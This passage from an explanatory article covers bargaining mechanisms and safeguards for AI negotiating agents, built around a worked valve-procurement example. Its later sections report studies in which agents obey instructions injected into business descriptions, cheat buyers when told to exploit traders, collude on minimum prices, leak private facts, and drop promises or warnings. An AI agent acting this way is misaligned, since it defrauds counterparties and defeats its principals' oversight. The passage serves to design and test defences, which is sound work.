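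Finally, the players have to agree on one equilibrium among many, since any share between 0.6 and 0.8 for the strong defender would work. The devices in the proof recognize only the exact devices they were written to accept, so one written for a share of 0.65 and another written for 0.7 would treat each other as deviators. The countries would then fight, even though both prefer either agreement to war.

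### Commitment races and binding threats

If committing early brings a larger share, each side has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it knows enough to choose good terms. In the war example, the challenger might bind itself to give at most 0.6 while the defender binds itself to accept at least 0.8. These commitments are incompatible, so they cause a war even though each side was trying to secure a better peace. Software speeds up this race because an agent can sign a binding contract in milliseconds, while its principal may need a day to check whether the terms make sense.

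DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that letting programs read each other's code doesn't prevent this. In their example, two assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| What the assistants choose | First assistant's payoff | Second assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

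The first assistant prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Each principal may believe that the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to an inflexible opponent. A principal who believes this does best to submit an inflexible program, such as "always slot 1". If both principals reason this way, the assistants don't schedule a meeting and both principals get 0.

Commitment devices also make threats more dangerous. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Once Bob has refused, the advertisements may only waste Alice's money, so Bob could reasonably treat the threat as a bluff unless Alice has bound herself to carry it out. Bob could try to deter her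 by committing never to give in, but if Alice commits anyway, both lose.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game works that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played. It is useful when the parties can't agree on what would happen without a deal. In the meeting example, each principal could tell its program to move to slot 3 whenever the two programs would otherwise choose different slots, as long as the other program has the same instruction. The inflexible programs would then get 1 each instead of 0.

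DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a principal never expects to lose by allowing this kind of renegotiation. The main assumption is that the other side's program won't punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. They also show that each player can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the meeting example. Nothing guarantees more, so the players may still miss the outcomes worth 3 and 1.

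Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, reduce the damage from a clash by letting the parties play for lower stakes. Suppose firms A and B are in a dispute where each can insist or yield, and B can also withdraw. Withdrawing always gives A 8 and B 0, so B would never choose it without compensation. Before the dispute, the firms agree to write down "insist" or "yield" and to let a binding contract turn what they wrote into real actions and payments:

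| What they write | Payoffs without the contract (A, B) | Payoffs with it (A, B) | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both insist with probability 5/12; otherwise both yield |
| Only A insists | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B withdraws and A pays B 3 |
| Only B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B withdraws and A pays B 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B withdraws and A pays B 4 |

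Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so any choice that was better for a firm before is still better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect the firms to write down whatever they would otherwise have done. If they do, neither can lose by signing. This is an assumption about behaviour, and it would fail if a firm became bolder because a clash was less harmful.

The firms can also avoid a real clash by agreeing to pay an outsider instead. Suppose B can't withdraw, so their total payoff is −18 if both insist and 6 otherwise. If both write "insist", they choose actions with a total payoff of 6 and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as before. In exchange, the outsider pays them a fee beforehand. If each firm insists with probability 1/6, as in one equilibrium, the outsider can expect to receive 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, on average. The firms can charge that amount as the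 fee and share it whatever happens. The outsider must have no influence on what the firms write, or it could profit by getting both to write "insist".

Safe improvements limit the damage when bargaining fails, but the players must also bargain over which improvement to use. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made safe improvements much more common. The payments also made it harder to agree on one, because they let each side ask for more of the gain.

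Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to threats. Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. The agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money and has the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal and have some reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat.

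The study tested on 101 scenarios whether models would treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where burning money had nothing to do with a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the study tested only the agent receiving the threat. It is still unknown whether a threatening agent would switch to the harmless threat of burning money.

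### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared binding arrangements with looser ones across the same models and games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each model's instructions were to maximize its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the version described above.
- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared fund.
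- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

Each game was run once without any mechanism and then with each of four mechanisms. Under the repetition mechanism, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under the reputation mechanism, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

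The other two mechanisms are commitment devices. With mediation, a player could let a mediator with a published plan choose its action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect on behalf of a player who delegated alone. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 earned by cooperating, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

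In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average across all models | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not measured |
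| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, so differences in their results reflect how well these models used them. Reputation did worst, and adding more history made its results worse. Under reputation, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude made uncooperative first-round moves at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which left later partners with bad records to react to.

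Selection raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts, but without a mechanism it eliminated the little cooperation there was. Much of the improvement came from dropping weaker models. For instance, GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation in the mixed population, partly because it often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better.

Not every model did well under contracts, despite the high average. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Payments can move gains from one player to another, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A principal should therefore check what a proposed contract pays its own side, as well as whether it leads to cooperation. The contracts also varied in quality. In the public goods game, 94% of the models' contracts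 made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's contracts did so, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. CoopEval shows that language models can write and accept useful commitments when the players know all the payoffs and software enforces every contract perfectly, with no oracle that could be bribed. Nobody has yet run a comparable test in which the agents hold private information and can make its disclosure conditional on what the other side has promised.

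## Combining the mechanisms and testing them against hostile agents

A pump maker needs 10,000 brass valves, and its agent has found a foundry the firm has never dealt with. The foundry knows what the valves cost to make, how many will be defective, whether it could repay a deposit and whether its agent has authority to sign. The pump maker knows its own budget and whether it seriously intends to buy. No single mechanism can handle all six facts, so a designer has to choose a mechanism for each and then check that they work together.

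All the figures in this example are invented. The foundry can make a valve for $8 and the pump maker would pay up to $11, so the sale would create a gain of $30,000. The foundry wants $30,000 in advance to buy brass.

### Choosing a mechanism for each fact

| Hidden fact | Mechanism | Reason for the choice | What both sides must still trust | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundry's cost and the pump maker's budget | An escrow service privately asks each side whether it accepts $9.50, last month's average price | Neither side can prove its limit, and each could use the other's to bargain | The escrow service and whoever publishes the average | Both limits, apart from the fact that each side accepts $9.50 |
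| Defect rate | A laboratory tests 150 randomly chosen valves before shipment | Anyone with the valves can measure them, whatever the foundry claims | The laboratory and whoever draws the sample | How the foundry makes the valves |
| Finances | A zero-knowledge proof that a balance signed by the bank is at least $50,000 | The bank holds good evidence, but the foundry wants to keep its accounts private | The bank, and the foundry not to spend the money | The exact balance and any debts |
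| Authority to sign | A chain of credentials starting from the company register | Anyone can claim to act for a foundry | The register, and the foundry to protect its key | The agent's other permissions |
| Seriousness | A $1,000 bond, which the pump maker forfeits if both sides accept the price and it then refuses to sign | The bond costs most to someone who never meant to buy | The escrow service | Which other suppliers the pump maker is talking to |

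The agents check credentials first because that takes the least work, then the bank proof, then the price. If both accept $9.50, they sign a contract for $95,000. The pump maker pays the deposit and puts the remaining $65,000 in escrow until the laboratory signs a statement that the batch passed. If the batch fails, the escrow service returns the $65,000 and the foundry owes the pump maker a refund of the deposit.

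The fixed price gives up some deals to protect privacy. Neither agent can change the price by exaggerating, so each does best to answer honestly, but the sale fails if both limits are above $9.50 or both are below it. If both values were uniform on 0 to 1, a fixed price of 1/2 would lead to a sale in a quarter of meetings, with an average gain of 1/2 per sale. This would capture 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% in the sealed-offer auction, but in the auction each side could work out the other's offer from the final price.

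### What the checks cost and prevent

| Check | Assumed problem | Average loss without the check | Loss prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 1% of agents lack authority and disappear with the deposit | $300 | $300 | $1 |
| Proof of balance | 4% of foundries fail before repaying the deposit, and the proof catches half of them | $1,200 | $600 | $20 |
| Laboratory test | 20% of foundries deliver 6% defective valves instead of 1%, and each extra defect costs $40 | $4,000 | $3,420 | $930 |
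| Private price check | In 15% of open negotiations, the buyer's agent reveals its budget and pays $1 more per valve | $1,500 | $1,500 | $200 |
| Bond | 20% of enquirers waste $1,500 of the foundry's time | $300 | $300 | $20 |

The laboratory rejects a batch if more than four of the 150 valves fail. This rule catches 95% of bad batches and wrongly rejects about 2% of good ones. A bad batch would cost the pump maker $20,000, while replacing a rejected one costs $2,000 in delays, so each bad batch caught saves $18,000. The test costs $900, and wrongly rejecting good batches adds about $30 on average.

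Together, the checks cost $1,171 and prevent average losses of $6,120. The 20% figure for bad foundries is a guess, but the laboratory test is worthwhile if the true figure is above about 5.5%. The test would not be worthwhile for an order of 2,000 valves, because it would cost about $906 and prevent a loss of $684.

These calculations assume that each check works as designed. A hostile agent would look for ways around the checks, and five of those ways need separate tests.

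### Instructions hidden in disclosed text

The pump maker's agent will read the free text in the foundry's brochure and the laboratory's report along with the figures. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such text to make the agent obey them instead of its principal.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI assistants against manipulative businesses in a simulated market, where the assistants bought restaurant meals or building work for customers. The researchers added fake credentials, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or injected instructions to a business's description, then measured the average number of payments it received out of a possible three.

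Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one payment to the manipulative business, although Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market when the injected instructions were more forceful. Injected instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake credentials and fake reviews also worked well on the last two.

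Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later experiments have used different tests, so it's unclear how much resistance to the same tricks has improved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports one encouraging result. A Claude agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, without being warned that any might be unreliable. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

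Text can mislead an agent without looking like an instruction. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a plausible compatibility note in a retrieved document led GPT-5.1 to choose a weaker security setting in all 40 trials. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss this note, and paraphrasing the document would preserve the bad advice.

The pump maker can reduce this risk by separating the agent that reads from the one that acts. A reading agent with no power to sign or pay extracts a few fixed fields, such as the number of failed valves. Ordinary software checks the signatures on those fields before passing them to the negotiating agent. The pump maker can test this setup by running the same negotiation many times with and without the foundry's free text, keeping every verified field the same. If the agent's choices differ more with and without the text than they do between identical runs,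 the text is influencing them. In live logs, a warning sign is an agent that reads an outside document and then contacts a new address or drops a requirement.

The order in which offers arrive can also distort a choice. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A foundry could therefore win by replying before its competitors had finished their proofs. The pump maker's software should hold all offers until a deadline and then show them in random order.

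### A claimant and its checker working together

The laboratory test is the most valuable check in the example, and *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for how much inspection matters. The study simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each, then put one of five models in charge of 20 of those agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of those agents' agreed sales went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, ranging from 16.2% for GPT-5.5 to 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

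Cheating raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that every inspection would expose the problem and every buyer would refuse the item. Average earnings fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones, so inspection would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating. The 14 bad sales that still went through all involved shipped goods, which buyers had accepted without inspecting them. This is a good reason to inspect goods before they are shipped.

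Checking a claim doesn't help if the checker colludes with the agent making it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message format that requires evidence from a source other than the agent making the claim. As with Basu's tool receipts, separate software logs what the agent did, and signed log entries accompany the agent's messages. In a test with 712 false messages, PCM accepted 10, while Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Those protocols mostly verify who sent a message or approved a purchase, so the test measures them on a task they weren't designed for. PCM also assumes that whoever runs the log is honest, so it doesn't protect against collusion between that party and the agent.

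None of these experiments tests a claimant and a checker that collude. The closest evidence comes from a pricing game in which Anthropic told each of three to eight agents to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Having a second laboratory retest some of the batches that passed would reveal collusion between the foundry and the first laboratory. With the figures above, about 3% of an honest laboratory's passed batches would fail a second test, compared with about 20% for a laboratory that passes everything. In 50 retests, the honest laboratory would have one or two failures and the other about ten. One buyer rarely orders enough to see this difference, so a marketplace should pool results across buyers. Retesting one batch in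 ten would add $90 to an average order.

The escrow service should choose the laboratory at random after the foundry has finished the batch, and pay it the same fee whether the batch passes or fails. If an AI agent does the checking, it should run on a different model from the agent it checks, since copies of a model may make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their separate versions of a program the same name.

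### Facts pieced together across sessions

The private price check reveals very little in one sale, but repeated answers can reveal the budget, just as they could reveal the bakery's bank balance. If the pump maker accepts $10.50 in June and refuses $11.50 in July, its budget is probably between the two. An agent can also leak information when it explains a refusal, for instance by mentioning that another supplier has offered faster delivery.

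*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, reports that agents often reveal private facts even when their instructions forbid it. It also reports that other parties can learn from patterns of refusals and concessions. A filter that checks one message at a time therefore stops only some leaks.

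They recommend a separate working memory for each counterparty, so that an agent talking to the foundry can't repeat what another supplier said. The agent can also use placeholders for private details, while other software inserts the real values each recipient is allowed to see.

Separate memories don't stop the foundry and another supplier from sharing what they learn, so the pump maker should keep a single record of everything its agents have revealed about each fact, across all sessions and counterparties. Before an agent answers a new question, software can calculate how far the combined answers would narrow the range of possible budgets, and block the answer if the range would become too small. Offering only one price per order also helps.

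To test for leaks, the pump maker could give one tester the transcripts of ten sessions and ask them to estimate the pump maker's budget. A second tester would estimate it from public information alone. If the first tester's average error is $0.30 and the second's is $2, the agents are revealing too much, even if no single message contains the budget.

### Falling back to unverified messages

Suppose the bank's proof service goes offline on the day of signing. The foundry's agent sends an ordinary file showing a balance of $70,000 and says the price expires tonight. An agent under pressure to finish may accept the file, so an attacker could avoid having to provide proof by making the service fail.

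A cautious agent may mark the balance "unverified", but that warning can be lost when the record is summarised or stored. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested a chain of small open models in which one summarised a request, another stored a shorter note and a third decided whether to approve it. The request included a claim that someone had authorised the action, with a warning that the claim was unverified. The deciding models approved 0% to 5% of risky requests when the warning was intact. They approved 57% to 81% after ordinary summarising and storage, which often dropped the warning. Telling the models to reject unverified claims made some safer, but others remained vulnerable or refused legitimate requests.

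Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, so that the status isn't lost when the claim is summarized. PCM similarly marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. In Ghosh's test, it rejected 626 of the false messages and flagged another 76 as unproven. For the valves, the software that releases the deposit should read this status itself and pay only if the balance is marked proven.

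The contract should also say what happens if a check isn't available. If the foundry can't prove its balance, the pump maker could put the whole $95,000 in escrow and pay no deposit. The foundry would then have to borrow money for the brass, but the pump maker would no longer depend on the foundry's finances.

A valid proof can also go out of date. All 10 false messages that PCM accepted cited real but outdated evidence, such as a software test that had passed before someone changed the code. The foundry could likewise prove its balance on Monday and spend the money on Tuesday. Repeating the proof just before payment shortens the time in which this can happen, and a bank guarantee for the deposit would eliminate the risk.

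One side can also weaken a check before anyone signs. *RAILS* (2026) describes a provider's agent that argues for a lower standard of verification, and a customer's agent that agrees without understanding the consequences. Suppose the foundry's agent says that testing 150 valves takes too long, and the two agents agree to test 30 and pass the batch if at most one fails. The test would then miss 46% of bad batches instead of 5%. *RAILS* recommends that both parties sign the exact terms the software will apply, and that the customer have time to refuse after seeing them. The software could also show the miss rate next to the sample size.

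The pump maker can easily test for this failure by switching off each check in turn during a trial and counting how many deals still go through. None should, except those that follow the agreed alternative. In live records, a counterparty whose checks often fail just before a deadline deserves a closer look.

### Ignoring a valid guarantee

An agent can also lose a good deal because it doesn't act on sound evidence. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents knew that some price would be profitable for both. The seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, and the seller came down only to 55. The negotiation ended in a trade that the experiment's safeguard blocked, so neither gained anything. If the pump maker's agent walked away from the foundry after every check had passed, its principal would lose a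 deal worth $15,000.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, also found that agents don't always use what they know. Five agents negotiated a series of projects, each needing four votes, while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this didn't reliably produce more agreements. Explicit guidance on how to use their trust scores raised the agreement rate by as much as 23 percentage points. Such guidance would probably also help agents use formal guarantees, which the experiment didn't test. The pump maker's instructions should therefore explain what each successful check means, for example that a bank guarantee makes the deposit safe even if the foundry fails.

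Groups can also overlook a member who holds the decisive evidence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong option, and gave each agent private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents evaluating a supplier together should therefore put verified facts in a shared record before discussing them.

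Agents may handle promises just as badly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. If the foundry has promised the pump maker delivery by June, only the pump maker should be able to change the date. Combining a record of who is owed each promise with a clear rule about who can release it improved the agents' behaviour.

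A test for this failure needs three versions of the same deal: one where the check passes, one where it fails and one with no check. An agent that makes the same decision in all three is ignoring the result. The pump maker should also review live negotiations that ended without a deal after every check had passed, since a log of completed sales would omit them.

### Controls between organisations

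The pump maker can make many of these changes alone, but some need the foundry's cooperation. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. For the third setting, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. The pump maker and the foundry start in this setting, and they can move to the second by joining the same marketplace or signing a framework agreement.

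One of the report's examples shows why shared controls help. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own because the seller has already relied on it.

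Reid and colleagues propose several controls for situations like this:

- **Confirmed terms:** before committing, both agents send a structured statement of what they think they are agreeing to, using shared definitions of words such as "delivery".
- **A clearance period:** the deal becomes final only after a delay, which gives both principals time to object.
- **Signed records:** each organisation signs the log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system links the logs.
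- **Joint tests:** the organisations run their agents together in a copy of the real environment, since neither can predict how the other's agent will behave.
- **An incident plan:** they agree in advance on how to respond if data leaks or an agent makes an unauthorised purchase.

A one-day clearance period would cause little trouble for the valve order, but it would be useless for a delivery slot that expires in ten minutes. Reid and colleagues acknowledge such drawbacks. Their report analyzes risks and possible controls but doesn't measure how well this package works.

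A joint test should include realistic deadlines and agents instructed to cheat, as well as cooperative ones. In BazaarBench, sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule. A foundry's agent with a monthly target might similarly promise the same production slot twice.

The two firms also need to repeat the test whenever either changes its agent's model. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a new model can change how an agent negotiates while the messages and protocols look the same. The pump maker could require the foundry to announce such changes, and could stop paying deposits until the new version passes the same trials.
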